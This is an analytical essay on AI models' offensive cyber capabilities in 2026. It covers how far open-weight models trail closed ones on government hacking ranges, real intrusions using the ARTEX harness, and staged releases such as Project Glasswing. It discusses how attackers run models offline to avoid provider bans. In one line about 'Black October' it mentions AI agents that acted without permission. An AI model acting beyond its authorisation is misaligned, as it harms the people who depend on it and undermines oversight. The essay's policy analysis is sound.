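Some attacks require few steps after the exploit. WannaCry spread from one computer to the next without anyone opening a message or visiting a page. Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, are an even clearer case because exploiting one can move the money directly. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 contracts that criminals had robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. A thief would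 still have to launder the money, but would not need to break into a network or fool an employee.

### How the uplift compares with phishing

AI brings similar gains in speed to phishing and exploit development, compared with a person working without it. Heiding and colleagues' system cut the work on a phishing email from 33 minutes to under three, making it more than 11 times as fast. An exploit that takes two days instead of two weeks is seven times as fast, and one that takes 12 hours is 28 times as fast. The two tasks differ more in how much a new model adds to older open-weight ones. The older models already write convincing phishing emails, so a new release can do little more than hold better conversations.

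AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on its narrower cyber tasks, and Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, so comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview gives a rough estimate of how much GLM-5.3 added to exploit development. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from the 18 Firefox patches, while Opus 4.6 built one. On ExploitGym the difference was about tenfold. If the two GLM models differ by as much, the release of GLM-5.3 let attackers build roughly eight to ten times as many exploits as they could with GLM-5.2. This estimate could be well off, because models that perform similarly on AISI's tasks may not be equally good at building exploits. Running both GLM models on the same recent patches would give a much better figure.

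A tenfold increase in exploits would not increase the number of victims tenfold, because phishing and exploits are partly alternative ways into a network. A criminal who can get in with a stolen password gains little from a new exploit. The added danger is greatest for organisations that phishing rarely works against, and for servers and devices that have no user to deceive.

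## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start of about four and a half months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds exploits nearly as well. Anthropic could not have extended that head start, because it does not control what Z.ai publishes. Restricting a closed model can therefore protect defenders' head start only until open-weight models catch up.

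The actual head start is often shorter, because organisations that get access late miss part of it and a rival company may start selling a similar closed model. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but most attackers could not use Mythos Preview at all.

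### Matching scores to release dates

Researchers estimate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a new open-weight model on the same test, then counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one available was then 93 days behind.

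The lag measured on an open-weight model's release day is the shortest wait that attackers face. For example, if closed models improve steadily and a new open-weight model comes out every six months, each four months behind on its release day, attackers wait four months for the new model's most advanced abilities. But they wait almost ten months for an ability just beyond the previous open-weight model, because closed models gained it almost four months before that model came out, and the next open-weight model arrived six months after it.

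The lag also varies a lot between releases. On the same index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026 AISI applied the method to hacking. It gave models 70 tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or breaking encryption. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI also ran each model 10 times on The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step route from the first foothold to the theft of data.

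On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI bases its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these two results. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The estimate is for the best open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

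The open-weight models were cheaper. A run that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek run made less progress, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

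### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

AISI warned that it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would also match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, gave an early indication. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, ran them together before the weights came out, and CAISI (2026) published the results.

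Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% but behind the leading US models' average of 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution on this test, while the leading models did so about 20 times in 41. CAISI called the assessment preliminary and based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark.

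On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 was probably less than halfway through the work at step 17.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to do that, about three and a half months before Kimi K3's weights were due for release. The lag is therefore short if measured between first successes, but longer if measured until an open-weight model is equally reliable, because the best closed models were already succeeding in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

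Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to the ability to keep a long operation on track after setbacks.

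### An open-weight match for Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier as of June 2026. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives details of the ranges.

| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
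|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with one vulnerable website to attack; other machines patched | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Never completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
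| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route in | Failed all 12 attempts | Failed all 12 attempts |

AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Kimi refused no requests, even though Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

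Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Kimi's true success rate on Doing Life could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%. Their similar average step counts make a large difference less likely, but AISI says it cannot exclude a modest one. Even 12 straight failures on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

No human defenders were active on any of the ranges. AISI cautioned that neither Doing Life range necessarily shows that a model could break into a well-defended network (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The tests also left out exploit development, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has overcome its predecessor's main weakness.

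Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. These prices are for a hosted service, whose operator could see the attacker's work. Running the model privately would cost more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular, so storing it at one byte per parameter would take the memory of at least 20 H200 processors. Saxe put the number for GLM-5.2 at eight.

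Faisal puts the lag between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at about four and a half months, in the lower half of AISI's July range. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same. Defenders get roughly as much notice as before, but the model that then reaches attackers is much more capable.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

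| Estimate, 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months |
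| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | About 4.5 months |

Barry's estimate, counted back from Z.ai's release of the weights in August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Both results can be right, because a model that is strong at building exploits may be weaker at the other skills an index measures.

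It is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a February model at hacking but only a December one overall. Open-weight models also trail in some other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual test using photographs of furniture assembly.

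The lag estimates are also imprecise because leading closed models come out months apart, so a small difference in score can change an estimate a lot. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks and matched only Opus 4.5, its lag on those tasks would have been almost seven months instead of four. AISI gives its range results less weight than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan that far ahead.

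Token limits may make open-weight models look less capable than they are. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a model that needs more tokens for the same work may run out before it finishes. AISI allowed 200 million tokens per attempt in its December tests. An attacker is more likely to be limited by money than by tokens. For the $85 that one Opus run costs, the attacker could let GLM-5.2 use about 185 million tokens, or run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times.

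Testers may also get weaker results from a model they don't know well. AISI made no special effort to find the best setup for the open-weight models in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

A lag estimated only from well-known public tests could be too short, because the test problems may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

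Despite these caveats, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable working estimate for hacking, since several groups using different tests got results within that range. But defenders should plan for a lag closer to 4 months, especially for any single skill that an open-weight developer has chosen to train.

### What could change the lag

A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. This helps the new model catch up faster, but only on subjects the stronger model's answers cover. The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few responses to such requests. A model trained on that collection could do well on ordinary tests without learning to build exploits.

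The explanation fits Kimi K3, which was only 95 days behind in general ability but never achieved full code execution. If the explanation is correct, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of hacking skills to other models as well as stopping individual attackers. The delay may be brief, however. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and its weights came out about a month after Kimi K3's.

Chip controls could lengthen the lag. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. With fewer chips, those companies might release new models less often. In the hypothetical case above, releasing a new open-weight model every 12 months instead of every six would raise the longest wait from almost 10 months to almost 16, even if each model was still four months behind on release day.

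Controls on China would not affect American developers who publish weights. On Raschka's index, the best US open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which trailed the closed frontier by 177 days, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese open-weight models, the lag in general ability that day would have been less than three months longer. The lag in hacking ability could have grown by more or less than that, since the index does not measure hacking separately.

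Raschka points out that closed developers may reach a given score privately long before they release a model, in which case the published lags understate their lead. This gives defenders more time only if they can use the private model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to defenders in February and releases it to the public in June, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The lag is usually counted from public release, which gives four months, but defenders had the model for eight months before it was matched. If the company had kept the model to its own staff until June, defenders would have had only four. If it had never shared the model outside the company, defenders and attackers would both have got that level of ability in October.

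### The forecast for 2027

Closed models are already well ahead of Mythos 5. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027. AISI published its result almost three months into that lag.

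The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a less precise forecast, which Martin quotes: the capabilities of today's best closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". That forecast allows for a longer lag, since even if the lag doubled to 14 months, an open-weight model would reach GPT-6 Astra's level by November 2027.

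## What real attacks show so far

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using open-weight models in serious intrusions, including data thefts from South Korean banks. In the bank attacks, which are the best-documented case, they relied mainly on a cheap mid-range model and an old kind of flaw, not on the exploit-building skill that had made GLM-5.3 alarming. But public evidence is limited, and it covers misuse of closed models much better than misuse of open-weight ones.

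### A year of banned accounts

One of the largest public collections of cases comes from Anthropic, which develops closed models. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each attacker's methods to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Attackers used two-thirds of the accounts (560) to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, but only 54 to move between machines inside a network.

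Attackers' use of AI shifted towards the later stages of an attack over the year. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six.

With hundreds of accounts, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in what Anthropic noticed is more plausible. If the company got better at catching serious attackers, their share would have grown even if attackers had not changed. Similarly, phishing may have fallen because phishers moved to other models. The scores also reflect what people tried to do with AI, not how much damage they caused. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report includes some of the same results, so it does not independently confirm them.

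The least-skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. This fits the idea that AI supplies expertise beginners lack, although attackers may not succeed with every technique they try.

### Open-weight models in real intrusions

Anthropic's cases all involve Claude, so evidence about open-weight models has to come from elsewhere. In June 2025, Google found that malware from the Russian group APT28 was using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands during operations against Ukraine. The security engineer Julien Vehent calls it the first malware observed using a language model in a real attack (*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, 2026).

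Most of the 2026 cases involve ARTEX, a free penetration-testing harness released in July. It has no model of its own and runs whichever one the user chooses. According to an FBI notice described in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026), attackers had been using it since at least August against governments, banks, hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations.

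Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session records from the attackers' servers. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6. The breaches exposed personal information on roughly 67,000 people, according to myITforum's *ARTEX Explained*, although the amount of stolen data was unconfirmed when CrowdStrike published its findings.

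GLM-5.3 played a part in a serious attack within weeks of its release, but the breaches would probably have happened even if Z.ai had withheld it. DeepSeek was the main model, and Grok was also available for supporting work. The attacker got in through a type of access-control mistake that Vehent says security testers have been reporting for twenty years.

The Korean case is more worrying as evidence about open-weight models in general. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash gave testers a large uplift in Yu and colleagues' trial, and criminals in the Korean case had already chosen it for attacks on real networks.

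State-backed groups used ARTEX too. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used it to compromise the IT software company ConnectWise and reach its customers, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The campaign reached more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026). Most of the targeting failed. But in several cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, according to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026).

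We can learn little about AI from the sign-in rate, because a simple script can make thousands of attempts a minute. The three-hour figure is more informative, but measuring uplift would require comparing it with similar attacks by people working without AI.

A second group with links to China combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports more than 200 targets and extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. It notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

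### Whether the attackers ran the models themselves

Vehent thinks these attacks show that banning accounts no longer works as a defence, but that follows only if the attackers ran the models on machines they controlled. DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a hosted service, and CrowdStrike's phrase "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" suggests that the spies may have used hosted services. If so, a provider could have detected and banned them, and the publication of the weights mattered less than it seems.

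Other cases provide better evidence of private use. In September, Google reported that hackers linked to China were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). Vehent identifies the models as open-weight. The victims were paying for the computing, so the high cost of running a large model may deter these attackers less than Lambert's estimates suggest. The North Korean group Kimsuky has also moved its AI offline, where providers can't ban the group or log its activity, according to the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 in *THE OFFLINE TURN*. The writer considers this an adaptation rather than a breakthrough, because AI has mostly made North Korean operations faster, more numerous and more polished.

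The free harness may have mattered as much as any of the models. ARTEX's author withdrew the code on 8 October, after its misuse became public, but other people had already copied it. In early November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Some presumably belonged to legitimate testers, but the failed withdrawal shows that attackers can keep a released harness, just as they can keep a model's weights.

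### Black October

So many critical flaws and security incidents came to light in October 2026 that experts began calling the month "Black October". The label covers very different events. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes flaws that researchers found with AI, attacks by people using AI, AI agents that acted without permission, and human error. Only the attacks by people are evidence that criminals or spies misused models.

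The most important disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws about ten years old in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers used AI models to help find them, and PHP's maintainers published fixes on 21 October. That day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not seen anyone exploit them. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were using and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes.

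Attackers therefore needed no more than about five days, while agencies that met CISA's deadline could have been exposed for eight days. This is the shrinking patch gap that the laboratory tests of exploit-building suggested. But CISA's listing does not show whether AI wrote the exploits, and attackers could move quickly before AI was any help. In December 2021, they exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, within days of its disclosure.

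The visible damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026) lists emergency patching, government warnings and temporary website outages. CrowdStrike had judged on 23 October that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread exploitation. But at the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert notes that the cryptocurrency industry has a very long history of hacks, which makes the incident a poor indicator of new harm from AI.

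Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that defenders find. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) lists 622 flaws in Microsoft's July security update, 62 of them critical. Only two, or one in 311, had already been exploited. That proportion will have grown since, because a published fix helps attackers find the flaw, but a surge in discoveries does not necessarily mean a surge in attacks. Finding more flaws may even make people safer once they have installed the fixes.

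Until then, the surge puts more pressure on the people who have to install the fixes. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. Yang thought this might be temporary, because AI could eventually install fixes automatically. For now, people have to keep installing new ones. On 19 November PHP's maintainers fixed another serious flaw, phpAfterShell, reported by the security company Depthfirst. Servers with only the October fixes were still vulnerable to it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

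### A defence with an open-weight model

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is unusual because the public knows something about the AI both sides used. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models and the defenders used the open-weight GLM-5.2, the reverse of what people usually assume when they debate open-weight models.

The case shows that an open-weight model can help defenders during a live attack, and that a capable defender can adopt a new one quickly, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in June. It does not show how much the release added. If Z.ai had held the model back, Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model, so the marginal benefit, like marginal risk, should be measured against that alternative. Nothing public indicates how well an older model would have done.

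### Why the record is hard to read

When attackers run a model privately, no provider has records of its use, so investigators usually depend on the attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike identified the models used in the Korean attacks from files on the attacker's server, and it learned about the espionage campaign because a control server intermittently exposed the group's tools and records. More careful attackers would leave less to find, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless ones.

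Victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Vehent notes that no single request in the Korean attacks looked abnormal, and that the intrusion became visible only when weak signals appeared together. It can be hard to tell even whether an AI was involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* concludes that the company's data on the ConnectWise attack fit Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but the data show scripted tools with a person steering them.

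The name of a tool also doesn't always show which model an attacker used. ARTEX works with any model, and Claude Code can too. The Korean attacker used Claude Code to run DeepSeek, GLM-5.3 and Grok. So when a report says that an attacker "asked Claude" something in a Claude Code session, another company's model may have answered.

Identifying the attacker is also hard. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker in the Korean case was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. It based this partly on the attacker's use of ARTEX, which a Chinese researcher made but anyone could download. The Chinese-language prompts are stronger evidence.

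Reports of AI attacks may also be exaggerated. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Huntress and Check Point all sell security products, and an attack by AI gets more attention than one by a script. Private use of open-weight models probably causes undercounting, while publicity may cause overcounting, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### What a lack of known attacks is worth

The GLM-5.3 case shows that a short period without reported attacks can be misleading. CrowdStrike published its findings on the Korean attacks the day after Lambert's October post about the lack of visible change. The findings did not refute Lambert's main prediction, which was about crippled infrastructure, but the attacks had been going on while there seemed to be little activity. The official warning about ARTEX took longer. The FBI issued its notice in November, about three months after the first attacks it described.

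An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much weight to give a lack of reported attacks. Suppose an analyst thinks a new open-weight model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it will lead to one serious attack within a year. If it is dangerous, the chance that the attack has happened is 50% after one month, 80% after three months and 100% after a year. If the attack has happened, the chance that someone has publicly reported it is 30%, 60% and 90% at those times. A report identifies the model 80% of the time if the attacker used a hosted service, but only 30% of the time if the attacker ran it privately.

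| Time with no known attack | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous, if attackers use a hosted service | The same, if attackers run it privately |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 49% |
| Three months | 38% | 46% |
| One year | 22% | 42% |

After one month with no attack publicly linked to the model, the analyst has learned almost nothing, whether the model is hosted or run privately by attackers. A year with none is fairly reassuring about a hosted model but much less so about a privately run one, because 73% of attacks using the latter would never be publicly linked to it.

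The number of attacks also matters. If a dangerous model led to ten private attacks in a year instead of one, and investigators had the same independent chance of linking each to the model, the probability of missing all ten would be only about 4%. A year with no linked attacks would then reduce the analyst's 50% estimate to about 4%. Finding no linked attacks is therefore much stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few, but a few could still matter if careful state hackers carried them out against valuable targets.

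After three months, it is still unclear whether criminals have used GLM-5.3 to build new exploits. The Korean and ConnectWise cases don't settle this, because the attackers did not rely on zero-days. There is little evidence yet of how attackers will use Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after the attacks on the Korean banks, ConnectWise and the foreign ministries.

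## What staged releases have achieved

Attackers can already download models that match what Anthropic restricted in the spring of 2026. A staged release can therefore only delay them, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Defenders can act on early access, which means they need something to fix.
2. They act before the head start ends.
3. Their fixes reach the people who use the software.
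4. Nobody else publishes an equally able model first.

When OpenAI withheld its voice generator, most defenders had nothing to patch. Software flaws are a better test of staged release, because developers who learn of a flaw early can fix it.

### The value of a head start

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 150 a month. A five-month head start would let them fix 750 before attackers get the model, compared with 75 for a two-week head start.

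Users then have to install the fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who has not installed it may be in more danger than before. The table shows the situation on the day attackers get the model, for a company that takes two months to install each fix.

| Head start | Flaws with a published fix | Fixes the company has installed | Flaws still open at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
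| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two weeks | 75 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Five months | 750 | 450 | 550 |

Fixing some of the flaws helps, even though an attacker needs only one. Suppose the company's software contains 10 of the 1,000 flaws, and attackers build exploits for a tenth of those that remain unfixed. With no head start, there is a 65% chance that at least one exploit works against the company. A two-week head start lowers this to 62%, even if the company installs every fix immediately. A five-month head start lowers it to 22% if the company installs fixes immediately, but only to 43% if it takes two months to install them.

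Paying more people to write fixes could also achieve as much as doubling the head start, because defenders who fixed 300 flaws a month would fix 750 in two and a half months.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University had published their own reproduction of the full model in August.

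No wave of abuse followed the Brown release, and its aftermath gives a rough idea of what would have happened without staging. But GPT-2 wrote far less convincingly than later models and could not find software flaws, so its case is a poor guide to models that can find them.

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly, and the result was much the same as if Meta had published them itself. Meta did publish the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

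A controlled download fails as soon as one recipient shares the files. Unauthorized users can get into a hosted model too, but the developer can cut off their access. A blog post by Propelex (2026) mentions a group of Discord users who got into an early version of Mythos without permission.

### Who had Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of their use and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

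About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

The original partners had about 20 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the June group had at most 12. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published a model that came close to Mythos at building exploits.

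### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

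Fixes to open-source software came much more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, 1,094 of them serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

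Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they conventionally get before a flaw becomes public. Some fix flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic argued that publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep the details secret for a while, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results.

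Later counts differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Serious flaws in partners' software | More than 10,000 found |
| Anthropic, May | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 75 of about 530 fixed |
| Anthropic, October | Verified flaws of any severity that partners found from April to July | At least 129,000 found |
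| VulnCheck, November | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 of 37,966 marked as fixed |

The October figure comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It is based on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But the figure counts flaws found, and an attacker can still use a flaw that a company has found but not repaired.

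The lowest figure, 217 fixes, comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls it "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents 217 as the result of the whole project, which can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed more than that. The ledger behind the figure appears to cover only the open-source scan, because it opened with the same 23,019 findings that Anthropic reported for that scan in May. It probably misses some open-source fixes too, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

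Still, little of the open-source work in the ledger was complete when the head start ended. On 8 September, within two weeks of GLM-5.3's release, the ledger listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. Over the next eight weeks, it gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some of those findings will be false alarms or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six low-severity.

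This weakens the argument that Glasswing explains the relative calm after August. The argument is stronger for commercial software, whose makers employ people to write fixes, than for open-source projects that depend on volunteers. Anthropic's spending also looks unbalanced. The company said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them, yet it initially offered 25 times as much money for using the model as for supporting maintainers. It later began working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers handle the reports.

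VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws, because most attackers never get to use a flaw that defenders fix before attackers learn of it.

### If Anthropic had not restricted Mythos

Defenders could probably have found many of the same flaws without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with Glasswing, but also with a surge in spending on finding flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When curl's maintainers first tried Mythos Preview, after other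 AI scanners had already checked their code, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

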